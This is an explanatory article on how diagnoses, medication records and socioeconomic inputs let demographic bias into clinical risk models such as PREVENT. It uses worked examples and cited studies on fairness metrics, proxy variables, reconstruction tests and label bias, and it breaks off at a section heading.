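# How comorbidities, medication records and socioeconomic variables carry demographic bias into clinical risk prediction

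## Clinical risk models and how group differences are measured

A clinical risk model is a formula that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome, such as a heart attack, a stroke or a serious bleed, within a stated period. Its inputs, called covariates, are facts about the patient that help predict the outcome, such as age, blood pressure, a diabetes diagnosis or a prescription. Developers fit the formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The recorded outcome they train the model to predict is called the label, and it may differ from the outcome that matters. For example, a billing code for stroke shows that a doctor diagnosed a stroke, but the patient may not have had one.

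A clinical risk model outputs a probability, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Under the current US cholesterol guideline, summarised in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026), doctors should start lipid-lowering treatment, usually a statin, in adults whose ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 5% or more. At 3% to just under 5%, treatment is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated that lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5%, with the same equations, adds about 7.4 million US adults to those who take a statin or should be offered one.

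Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that risk, unlike blood pressure, cannot be measured in a single person. A 10% risk means that about 10 in 100 patients with similar covariates had the outcome. If the developer picks different covariates, the same patient is compared with a different group and gets a different risk estimate.

Much of the evidence on group differences comes from cardiology. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US heart organisations issued in 2013, estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke and have separate formulas for Black and White women and men. Their developers used data from five community studies with 20,338 White and 4,288 Black participants, according to Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*. The American Heart Association replaced the equations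 in 2023 with PREVENT, which has separate formulas for women and men and does not use race. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (2026) lists the inputs of the basic version: age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking, one diagnosis (diabetes) and two medication records (blood pressure drugs and statins). An expanded version can add a socioeconomic variable, the Social Deprivation Index, which scores social disadvantage in the patient's zip code.

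CHA2DS2-VASc is a simpler tool that scores stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It adds points for age, female sex and conditions such as heart failure, diabetes and a previous stroke, and doctors use the total when deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner. Other models predict harm from medicines as part of pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of such harm. One might estimate the chance that a patient on an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, a common class of antidepressant) will have a serious bleed, so that the doctor can monitor the patient more closely or choose another drug.

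### Why developers leave race out

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, sex or age, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider it unfair. A model is unaware of a protected attribute if it doesn't use that attribute as an input. PREVENT is therefore unaware of race but not of sex. Most clinical tools are unaware of race. In *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined 690 instruments on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, and found that only 13 used race or ethnicity as an input. Age, the most common input, appeared in about a third.

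Developers and their critics give several reasons for leaving race out of risk models. Mensah (2026) writes in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that race is a sociocultural construct rather than a biological variable, and that the older kidney equations that included it artificially raised the estimates for people of African descent. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports that PREVENT's developers left race out because readers might take a race term to imply genetic or biological determinism. Paulus and Kent cite other developers who were uneasy about "race-based" medical decisions. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes how medical bodies have also come under political and social pressure to drop race, though some researchers warned early on that removing a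 strong predictor could make disparities worse.

A formula with no term for race must return the same number for two patients who match on every other input. Omitting race to prevent bias therefore rules out the plainest kind of discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy "fairness through unawareness" and notes that it does not always work. It can fail because other inputs can stand in for race. A proxy variable is one correlated with a protected attribute, so a model that uses it can partly reproduce the effect of using the attribute. Zip code in a segregated city is an obvious example.

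### Measuring the gap between two groups

In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B into two bands, with predicted risks of 10% and 40%. Doctors flag everyone in the 40% band as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with predicted risk of 10% (number who had the outcome) | 800 (80) | 500 (50) |
| Patients with predicted risk of 40%, all flagged (number who had the outcome) | 200 (80) | 500 (200) |
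| All patients who had the outcome | 160 (16%) | 250 (25%) |
| Share of all patients flagged | 20% | 50% |
| Share of true cases flagged | 50% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of patients without the outcome flagged | 14% | 40% |

A risk model is calibrated within groups when predicted risk matches observed risk in each group. Calibration is perfect here because, in both groups, 10% of patients in the lower band and 40% of those in the upper band had the outcome, as predicted.

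The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged as high risk. Here it is 50% minus 20%, or 30 percentage points. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. The model missed 80 of 160 cases in group A and 50 of 250 in group B. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in the share of true cases flagged, 80% in group B minus 50% in group A, which is also 30 points. The two gaps match only by coincidence, since they have different denominators.

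AUROC, the most widely reported measure, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can hide large errors in the size of the predicted risk. If every predicted risk in group B were halved, the AUROC within group B would stay the same, but calibration would be much worse. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients in northern California. The equations ranked risk more accurately among Asian patients than among White patients (0.83 against 0.79 on a version of AUROC suited to follow-up data), yet they overestimated cardiovascular risk in Asian patients and underestimated it in White patients.

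Few developers assess more than how well a model ranks patients by risk. Rountree and colleagues reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Comparisons of AUROC or similar measures across groups were fairly common, but none of the papers evaluated a fairness metric such as demographic parity or equal opportunity.

### Why the gaps cannot all close

The model in the table is perfectly calibrated but misses half the cases in group A. To detect 80% of group A's cases, doctors would need to find 48 more, all in the lower band, where only one patient in ten has the outcome, so they would have to flag 480 more people. They would then flag 68% of group A and 50% of group B, and only 19% of the flagged patients in group A would have the outcome, compared with 40% in group B. Many patients in group A with a 10% risk would get treatment that patients in group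 B with the same risk would not.

Equalising the share of patients flagged would not raise group A's detection rate to 80% either. Flagging 300 more people from group A's lower band would bring the share flagged to 50% in both groups, but it would find only 30 more cases and raise group A's detection rate to 69%.

The obstacle is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the outcome, *T* the share of true cases flagged, *F* the share of patients without the outcome who are flagged anyway, and *V* the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome. Flagged patients with the outcome make up *pT* of the group and flagged patients without it make up (1 − *p*)*F*, so *V* = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). Rearranging gives

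*F* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*] × *T*

For group A, *F* is (0.16 / 0.84) × (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.5, or 14%. For group B, it is (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.8, or 40%. If two groups have the same *V* and *T* but a different *p*, then *F* must differ, unless the model has no false positives or misses every true case.

Paulus and Kent show the same conflict starting from equal error rates. Their example is a test that correctly identifies 80% of cases and 80% of non-cases in both groups, where 20% of one group and 30% of the other have the outcome. A positive result then means a 50% risk in the first group and about a 63% risk in the second. Making it mean a 50% risk in both would nearly double the false alarm rate in the higher-risk group, from 20% to about 39%. This dispute became public in 2016 over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. Race was not among its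 inputs, but it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its developers replied that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with the unequal error rates.

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025), a version of the model that included race predicted the correct total number of advanced cancers both in Black women and in Asian women. But it placed 75.3% of the advanced cancers in Black women in its intermediate or high risk categories, compared with 6.1% of those in Asian women, an equal opportunity gap of 69 percentage points.

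### A real difference, a wrong estimate and a harmful use

A gap in flagging rates is not enough to establish its cause, because the groups may really differ in risk. Among the Californian patients whom Yan and colleagues followed for about eight years on average, 7.9% of White patients and 3.2% of Asian patients developed cardiovascular disease. The White patients were also about eight years older, which must account for part of the difference. A model that gave both groups the same average risk would have been wrong about at least one of them. Real differences need not be biological or just. Poor housing or poor care can raise a group's true risk, and a model that predicts this higher risk is not making a statistical error.

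In other cases the estimate is wrong. When the breast cancer researchers removed race from their model, the predicted number of advanced cancers fell to 61% of the actual number in Black women and rose to 128% in Asian women. The false negative rate among Black women rose from 24.7% to 52.5%. Checking calibration within each group exposes this kind of error, but only if the label is accurate. If the records miss more illness in one group, a form of label bias, predictions can match the records perfectly and still be wrong. Paulus and Kent warn that nobody can reliably diagnose label bias from the data alone. Diagnosing it requires outside knowledge of how the records were produced.

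Finally, an accurate estimate can do harm through the decision it informs. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions in which everyone wants an accurate estimate, as when a patient and a doctor are considering a statin, from "polar" decisions, in which everyone being scored would prefer the score to go one way. When a hospital uses a score to ration places on a care programme, every patient would prefer a high one, and when the authorities use a score to screen for child abuse, every parent would prefer a low one. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness, as distinct from accuracy, is at stake only in polar decisions. The distinction is less clear in practice, as they partly concede, because doctors use the same kidney function estimate to set drug doses and to rank patients for transplants.

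Whether a model's false positives help or harm a group depends on how the flags are used. In the invented table, the model flags 40% of the patients in group B who never have the outcome, compared with 14% of those in group A. If a flag brings a free check-up, group B benefits. But if it leads doctors to withhold an effective antidepressant for fear of bleeding, patients in group B who would never have bled lose the drug almost three times as often as their counterparts in group A.

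A 2007 calculator estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and gave African American and Hispanic women lower odds. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that reliance on the calculator steered non-White women disproportionately towards another caesarean. They think the lower success rates probably reflected income, education and insurance. If so, its estimates could have been statistically accurate and still a poor reason to operate. The developers removed race from the calculator in 2021.

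### Coarse race categories

All of these measures need a record of each patient's group, and that record is often crude or missing. Danish law tightly restricts the collection of data on race and ethnicity, as Chakradeo and colleagues explain, so a developer there may be unable to check an unaware model for racial gaps. US hospitals do record race, but usually in a few broad categories.

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much model performance varies within those categories. They used 418,000 visits to one Boston emergency department where patients could describe themselves more specifically, which gave 26 groups within the four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White). They trained models to predict three outcomes: hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and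 a return visit within 72 hours. They scored the models on four performance measures. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the specific groups within a broad category than between the broad categories.

Differences in how often the outcome occurred explained a good deal of this, by the same arithmetic as in the table, while small samples did not explain most of it. For example, Brazilian patients, whom the hospital classifies as White, were admitted less often than White patients overall, and the model missed more of their admissions. The study covers a single hospital, so its findings about particular groups may not hold elsewhere.

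The general pattern has since appeared in PREVENT. Yan and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.84 for Asian patients overall, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the equations overpredict disease. The slope was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups (2026), a study of 542,848 adults, likewise found good performance overall but uneven performance among Asian ethnic groups.

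## How correlated covariates carry group differences into a score

An unaware model, which does not take group membership as an input, can still give two groups very different average estimates because the groups differ in their diagnoses, prescriptions and incomes. Part of that gap comes from real risk factors that are more common in one group. The rest comes from leaving group membership out when it affects the outcome, because the covariates correlated with it then pick up some of its effect.

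### The gap between average scores

Many clinical tools are linear scores, which multiply each covariate by a coefficient, or weight, and add up the results. For two groups A and B,

average score in B − average score in A = Σ *β*ⱼ × (average of *x*ⱼ in B − average of *x*ⱼ in A)

Here *β*ⱼ is the coefficient on covariate *x*ⱼ, and Σ sums over all covariates. A covariate contributes to the gap only if its coefficient is not zero and the groups differ in it. CHA2DS2-VASc, for example, gives one point for diabetes and two for a previous stroke. If diabetes were 10 percentage points more common in group B, B's average score would be 0.1 points higher. If previous strokes were 5 percentage points more common, that would add another 0.1 points. A difference in recorded diabetes raises B's average score by the same amount whether B's members have the disease more often or doctors merely test them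 for it more often.

Many risk equations add up the covariates on another scale, such as the logarithm of the odds, and then convert the total to a probability. For these equations, the formula gives the exact group difference in the total but is only a guide to the difference in probabilities.

### How a covariate picks up the effect of the group

Suppose that true risk depends on one covariate *X* and on group membership *G*, which is 1 in group B and 0 in group A:

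risk = *a* + *bX* + *gG*

If the developer leaves out *G* and fits a straight line to *X* alone, the coefficient on *X* comes out as

*b* + *g* × Cov(*G*, *X*) / Var(*X*)

Cov(*G*, *X*) is positive when *X* is more common in group B, and Var(*X*) is the variance of *X* across all patients. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the group has no effect of its own or *X* is equally common in both groups. Otherwise, patients with *X* are more likely to belong to one group, so their outcomes reflect more of that group's risk, and the fitted coefficient of *X* includes the difference.

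For example, suppose groups A and B have 100 patients each, and *X* is present in 20% of A and 60% of B. A patient's true risk is 10%, plus 5 percentage points if they have *X* and 10 points if they are in group B. The 80 patients with *X* include 20 from group A with a 15% risk and 60 from group B with a 25% risk, which gives 3 + 15 = 18 expected cases, or 22.5%. The 120 patients without *X* have 8 + 8 = 16 expected cases, or 13.3%. A model that cannot use *G* can do no better than predict these two averages.

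| | Share of the group | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A without *X* | 80% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Group A with *X* | 20% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Group B without *X* | 40% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Group B with *X* | 60% | 25% | 22.5% |
| All of group A | 100% | 11% | 15.2% |
| All of group B | 100% | 23% | 18.8% |

*X* now seems to add 9.2 points of risk when it really adds 5. With a covariance of 0.1 and a variance of 0.24, the formula gives the same answer, 5 + 10 × 0.1 / 0.24 ≈ 9.2.

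The model predicts 34 cases among the 200 patients and 34 occur, so a calibration check on the whole population would show no error, even though the predictions are wrong within each group. If doctors treat at a predicted risk of 20% or more, they will treat patients in group A who have *X*, whose true risk is 15%, and leave out patients in group B without *X*, whose true risk is 20%.

Leaving out the group also hides most of the real difference between A and B. The predicted averages are 3.7 points apart, while the true averages are 12 points apart. The breast cancer model described earlier erred in the same direction after researchers removed race from it.

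### When the extra risk is a recording error

Now suppose that the extra 10 points in group B are not real. Clinicians there record the outcome more often than it happens, and true risk in both groups is 10% without *X* and 15% with it. The records are unchanged, so the fitted model is the same. It predicts 22.5% for everyone with *X*, against a true 15%, and 13.3% for everyone else, against a true 10%. On average it overestimates risk by 5.8 points in group B and by 4.2 points in group A. Group A's own records are accurate, but its members get inflated estimates because the model attributes error in group B's records to *X*.

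Checking calibration within groups would make the problem worse. The developer would compare the predicted 18.8% in group B with the recorded 23% and conclude that the model underestimates B's risk. Adding *G* to the model would make it fit the records perfectly, but it would then predict 25% for patients in group B with *X*, whose true risk is 15%. Both explanations produce identical data, so only outside evidence, such as a chart review, can distinguish them.

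Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives a real case of a biased label. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using its own past admission decisions as the label. Its staff had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. Following the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, Zuiderveen Borgesius lists biased labels and proxies as separate routes to unintended discrimination. Both occur in the example with *X*, where the label creates a false difference between the groups and the proxy passes it on to individual patients. The same can happen when developers use the cost of care as the label for illness.

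### Redundant encoding

A clinical model may have dozens or thousands of covariates. If it omits group membership, the group's effect spreads over all the covariates correlated with membership. The coefficient on covariate *j* becomes *b*ⱼ + *g* × *d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ is that covariate's coefficient in a second regression, which predicts *G* from all the covariates together. The *R*² of this second regression is the fraction of the variation in *G* that the covariates explain, and it equals the share of the group's effect that passes into the gap between average predictions. With *X* alone, *R*² is one sixth, so 1.7 of the 10 points pass into the gap.

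A hypothetical example has 20 yes-or-no covariates, each present in 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Within each group they are unrelated to one another, and none affects risk. In a model with just one of them, its coefficient would be 2 points, and it would carry 0.4 points of the group's 10-point effect into the gap between the groups' average scores. With all 20 in the model, each coefficient is only 1.1 points, but together they carry 4.5 points. A developer looking for the source of the gap would find 20 small coefficients, and deleting any one covariate would reduce the 4.5 points only to 4.4.

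Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Many inputs each contain a little information about the group, and much of it overlaps, so the remaining inputs can make up for the loss of any one. This is the main reason deleting an obvious proxy such as zip code may achieve little.

Researchers can measure this with a reconstruction test, which checks how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute. They usually report the result as an AUROC, with group membership as the outcome. In the invented examples, *X* alone would give an AUROC of 0.70, and the 20 weak covariates together about 0.90.

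### Reconstruction tests on clinical data

The largest test on diagnosis codes was done to fill in missing data. In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) trained a neural network on age, sex and about 15,000 billing codes, using the records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. The network classified 66.8% of patients correctly as Black, Hispanic, White or Other, compared with 53.2% for always guessing "Other", the largest category. Its average AUROC over the four categories was 0.833. Logistic regression reached 0.807, so a simple model can find most of this information.

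Some of the informative codes are for diseases whose frequency differs between groups. Codes for sickle cell anaemia were associated with Black and Hispanic patients, and codes for Lyme disease and atrial fibrillation with White patients. But seven of the ten most informative codes recorded an examination, a screening test or counselling rather than a disease or symptom, so the records revealed race partly through how patients used health care. When Kim and colleagues deleted 30% of the entries at random, the AUROC fell only to 0.800, as one would expect if many entries carry overlapping information about race.

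Vital signs can also reveal race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) compared 844 Black and 844 White patients in US intensive care units, matched on age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74 using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, although the groups differed very little on any individual vital sign.

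Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor whose readings depend partly on skin colour. Without blood pressure, the AUROC was 0.72 using the sensor's oxygen readings and 0.60 using readings from arterial blood. Extracting the information didn't require a complex model, since Velichkovska and colleagues got 0.73 from logistic regression when they left out blood pressure, though only 0.61 with all four vital signs. Among patients with heart failure, their best model did no better than chance, though that subgroup must have been much smaller.

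Racial information is harder to remove from free text than from a table of codes. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed every explicit mention of race from nursing notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at one in New York. In the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could indicate race. Their models still distinguished Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. A group of 42 physicians who read redacted notes could not do so accurately, so a human reviewer may judge a dataset free of racial information when it isn't.

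Mentions of asthma, diabetes and sickle cell disease indicated that a patient was Black, and these conditions are more common among Black patients. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness indicated that a patient was White, although nurses should note these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues found that nurses also wrote "husband" more often about White patients, even among married women. After the researchers removed the strongest predictors from the Boston notes, the models still predicted race much better than chance.

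The same holds for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging AI to Detect ‘Hidden Signals’ in Electrocardiograms* describes a study that drew on about 10 million ECGs from 1.76 million people and kept only the people without heart or brain disease. The best model correctly identified them as Black or White more than 86% of the time. ECGs and pulse recordings also reveal age. In *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026), a model's summaries of such signals explained 61% of the variation in patients' ages. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* recounts that deep networks can recognise race in chest X-rays too.

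A low score on a reconstruction test is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed. To allow for this, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) sets out a protocol that starts with a simple classifier and then tries a more powerful one. Each classifier predicts a patient's race from a language model's internal summary of their medical record. The five race categories are equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

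### Information a model has but may not use

A successful reconstruction shows that group membership can be recovered from the inputs, but not that a risk model will use this information. In the formula above, the group's own effect on the recorded outcome, *g*, enters the gap multiplied by the share of group membership that the covariates reveal. A reconstruction test measures only that share. If *g* is zero, inferring group membership would not improve a model's predictions of the recorded outcome.

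*Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tested a neural network that detects a weakly pumping heart from ECGs. The network was trained in a population that was 96% White, but it worked about equally well in every racial group, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.96. A separate network could identify Black patients from their ECGs with an AUROC of 0.84, so the ECGs did carry information about race. The label for the heart condition came from an ultrasound measurement, which leaves less room for group differences in recording than a billing code does. The study compared only AUROCs, so it could have missed differences in calibration, and only 651 of the 52,870 test patients were Black.

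There is some evidence of harm from using nursing notes. Adam and colleagues simulated biased past treatment decisions, and models trained on the race-redacted notes reproduced the bias.

Group differences depend on how a model is trained as well as on its inputs. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) compared models that predict heart failure from ECGs. Racial differences in ranking accuracy were smallest for a model first trained on a large set of unlabelled ECGs and largest for a model with the same architecture that started from random values, although both had access to whatever racial information ECGs contain.

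A high score also does not establish that race has a distinct biological signature. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the models were predicting race through known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. The consequence for a risk model may be the same, since it can still distinguish the groups through those characteristics. But how well it can do so depends on local patterns, so a test result from one hospital may not hold at another.

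### Proxy capacity of a single covariate

Developers often want to know which individual covariates are proxies. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, offers a test from consumer lending, where US law forbids lenders to use race or stand-ins for it. Proxy capacity is how well a covariate lets someone recreate the protected attribute, and Sharma measures it at the covariate's most revealing value. The test divides the covariate's values into regions, finds the region where the protected group makes up the largest share of records, and flags the covariate if that share reaches a threshold *T*.

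A single threshold for all groups would not work. If a covariate counted as a proxy only when some region was 95% one group, a group that makes up 80% of the population could reach that level on weak evidence, and one that makes up 3% would almost never reach it. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence instead. This is the Bayes factor *B*, the number of times more common a region is among group members than among everyone else. For a group that makes up a share *π* of the population, the threshold is

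*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

In the worked example, *X* is three times as common in group B as in group A, and 75% of the patients who have it belong to B. The test flags *X* when *B* is 3, which sets the threshold at 75%, but passes it when *B* is 19, which sets the threshold at 95%. Sharma uses both values in different illustrations and lets the organisation choose, but suggests using covariates already accepted as legitimate, such as credit scores, as reference points.

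Checking the range of a covariate where group membership is easiest to predict catches proxies that average measures miss. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of all records but about 91% of those in one narrow range of a covariate. The correlation between the covariate and the group was 0.02, and the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. A code for sickle cell disease probably behaves like this in hospital data. It is a strong predictor of race among the patients who have it, but they are too few to have much effect on an average measure.

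The test's weakness is that it examines one covariate at a time. Each of the 20 weak covariates above has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and would pass even at the lower setting, but together they identify the group with an AUROC of 0.90. Sharma calls covariates that work jointly a complex proxy and concentrates on simple proxies. Because redundant encoding is the main difficulty in medical records, a developer would also need a reconstruction test on all the inputs together.

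Proxy capacity also does not depend on the outcome, whereas under the US Federal Reserve's definition a covariate is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a toy example in which a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts together predict loan defaults perfectly. Both lose all their predictive power when marital status is added to the model, so they were only proxies for divorce. Adding *G* to the model lowers the coefficient of *X* from 9.2 to 5, so by this standard *X* is partly a proxy and partly a risk factor in its own right.

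### Causal routes and the dispute over fairness

Group membership and a score can be connected in several ways. The connection is direct when a model has a term for race, or when a doctor treats two otherwise identical patients differently because of race. It is indirect when group membership affects another variable, called a mediator, that in turn affects the outcome. Fagan gives the example of discrimination that lowers the average income of Black Americans, and low income can then raise blood pressure and the risk of stroke. Group membership and the outcome can also have a common cause. Ancestry influences both how people describe their race and whether they inherit sickle cell disease, so self-described race and the disease are correlated although neither causes the other.

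All of these routes can produce the same correlation and so the same coefficient. Telling them apart requires other evidence, which is rarely decisive. In the ECG study from Mass General Brigham, the features that the model used to predict race looked similar in Black and White patients at birth and diverged with age. The model also misclassified more low-income White people as Black. The researchers take these patterns as a sign of social and environmental causes, which would make the ECG differences mediators. That is plausible, although some inherited differences also appear only in adulthood.

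People disagree about which routes are unfair. The strictest view is counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a loan applicant whose race changes while all other attributes stay constant. That version is too easy to meet, because any model that doesn't use group membership as an input passes automatically. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes a more demanding version, which requires working out the effect of changing the group under the true causal model. Income, neighbourhood and blood pressure could then change too, and most clinical models would probably fail. But the causal structure behind health records is rarely known, as Roy and colleagues note.

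US lending law is more permissive. A lender may use a factor that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default, and no less discriminatory means would do as well. Fagan applies this standard to models, arguing that developers should drop a proxy if doing so does not reduce accuracy, and that they should choose the model with less total proxy power when two are equally accurate. Developers would keep *X* under this test because it has an effect of its own. But accuracy here means agreement with the label, so if clinicians over-record the outcome in group B, the test favors covariates that predict the over-recording.

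High blood pressure causes strokes whether it results from bad housing, discrimination or genes. A medical model that followed the strict view and removed the part due to discrimination would underestimate the risk of the patients it had harmed. For decisions such as whether to offer a statin, it makes more sense to keep mediators that cause the disease. The case for excluding a covariate is stronger when it mainly reflects how clinicians treat or document a group. Many covariates, including most diagnosis codes, reflect both causes of disease and clinicians' practices.

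### A benchmark with known proxies

The true causes of disparities in real records are unknown, so Roy and colleagues built an artificial population in which the causes were known. For each of 16 diseases, they generated 12,000 patients with 15 sensitive attributes, including race, sex, age, income, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation. A hidden socioeconomic factor, with a different average for each race, determined income, education and deprivation and helped determine insurance. The risk models used only clinical variables, some of which were correlated with group membership, and none of the 15 sensitive attributes.

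In the main experiment, the researchers inflated those proxy columns for the disadvantaged group without changing anyone's true risk. They measured the result as the larger of two gaps between groups, in the share of true cases flagged and in the share of non-cases flagged. Averaged over the 16 diseases, the widest gaps were 54 percentage points by neighbourhood deprivation, 51 by income and by insurance, 27 by race and 3 by sex. In the diabetes task, all three types of model had respectable AUROCs of about 0.8. The size and order of the gaps reflect how the researchers constructed the population, so they don't indicate what to expect in real hospitals. The benchmark does show that error rates can still differ greatly between groups when every sensitive attribute is withheld.

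An audit can find "no significant difference" between groups simply because one group is too small. The 27-point gap by race was statistically significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases, because the smallest racial group had about nine true cases. The 11-point gap by age was never significant, but with so few cases the audit could not reliably have detected an age gap smaller than 33 points.

Roy and colleagues tried two corrections that did not change the model. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. But to apply these thresholds, a hospital has to know each patient's group, which is information that an unaware model does not use. Recalibrating the predicted risks within each group improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19, an example of the conflict between calibration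 and equal error rates.

The audit also includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish biased proxies from bad labels. It replaces the disadvantaged group's values in the proxy columns with values typical of the reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It then compares this change with how poorly the predictions fit the recorded outcomes in the disadvantaged group. When only one problem was present and the diagnostic used the right proxy columns, it gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. It could return only one answer, so when both problems were present, it identified the model as the source in 21 runs and the labels in 27.

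The diagnostic failed worst when the researchers pointed it at unrelated columns. A disparity due to proxies was present in all 48 runs, but the diagnostic never identified it. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, with no warning of a problem. Auditors in a real hospital are not given a list of the proxy columns, and in Kim and colleagues' data the information about race was spread over thousands of codes. Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the suspected proxies in advance, justify the choice on clinical grounds and publish the list with the result.

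## Diagnoses and test results that mean different things in different groups

A patient's record reflects the care they received as well as their health, so the same diagnosis, test result or missing entry can mean different things in different groups.

### From illness to code

Before a diagnosis can become a model input, the patient has to fall ill, reach a doctor, have the right test and get the right diagnosis, and then someone has to enter the code. Some patients with a disease can't afford a visit, some see a doctor who doesn't order the test, and some get treatment for a condition that nobody adds to the record. As Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, a model receives the same zero for patients who don't have a disease and patients whose disease nobody recorded.

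In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 200 with diabetes. At each of the four steps after a patient falls ill, group A loses 5% of its remaining diabetic patients and group B loses 15%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 200 | 200 |
| Reach a doctor | 190 | 170 |
| Have the test | 181 | 145 |
| Get the diagnosis | 171 | 123 |
| Have a diabetes code | 163 | 104 |
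| Have diabetes but no code | 37 | 96 |
| All patients with no code | 837 | 896 |
| Share of patients with no code who have diabetes | 4.4% | 10.7% |

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have diabetes, and the risk of a heart attack is 25% with diabetes and 5% without it. The overall risk is then 9% in both groups. Among patients with no diabetes code, the risk is 5.9% in group A and 7.1% in group B, because more of those in group B have uncoded diabetes. A model that cannot use group membership predicts 6.5% for all patients without a code. Its average prediction is therefore 9.5% for group A and 8.5% for group B, although the true risk is 9% in both.

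More generally, let *p* be the share of a group that has the disease and *s* the share of those people who have the code. If nobody has the code by mistake, the chance that a patient without it has the disease is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

A patient with no recorded diagnosis is more likely to have the disease when the disease is more common and when recording is worse, so a missing diagnosis is least reassuring in groups that have more illness and receive less care.

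*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 97,403 older patients at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, 4.3% of White patients and 5.8% of Black patients had a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis. Long-running studies of other populations suggest true rates of 10% for White people and 18.6% for Black people. If those rates apply in Los Angeles, a White patient with no recorded diagnosis has a 6% chance of having the disease and a Black patient has a 14% chance.

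The gap depends heavily on the estimate of the true rate. Tran and colleagues also counted patients whose records contained related diagnoses or drugs that suggest Alzheimer's disease, which gave rates of 18.7% and 21.5%. At those rates, patients with no recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis have a 15% chance of having the disease in one group and 17% in the other, so a missing diagnosis means nearly the same in both. But this second estimate comes from the same records, and patients who never reached a specialist may lack the related entries too.

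### How much incomplete records matter

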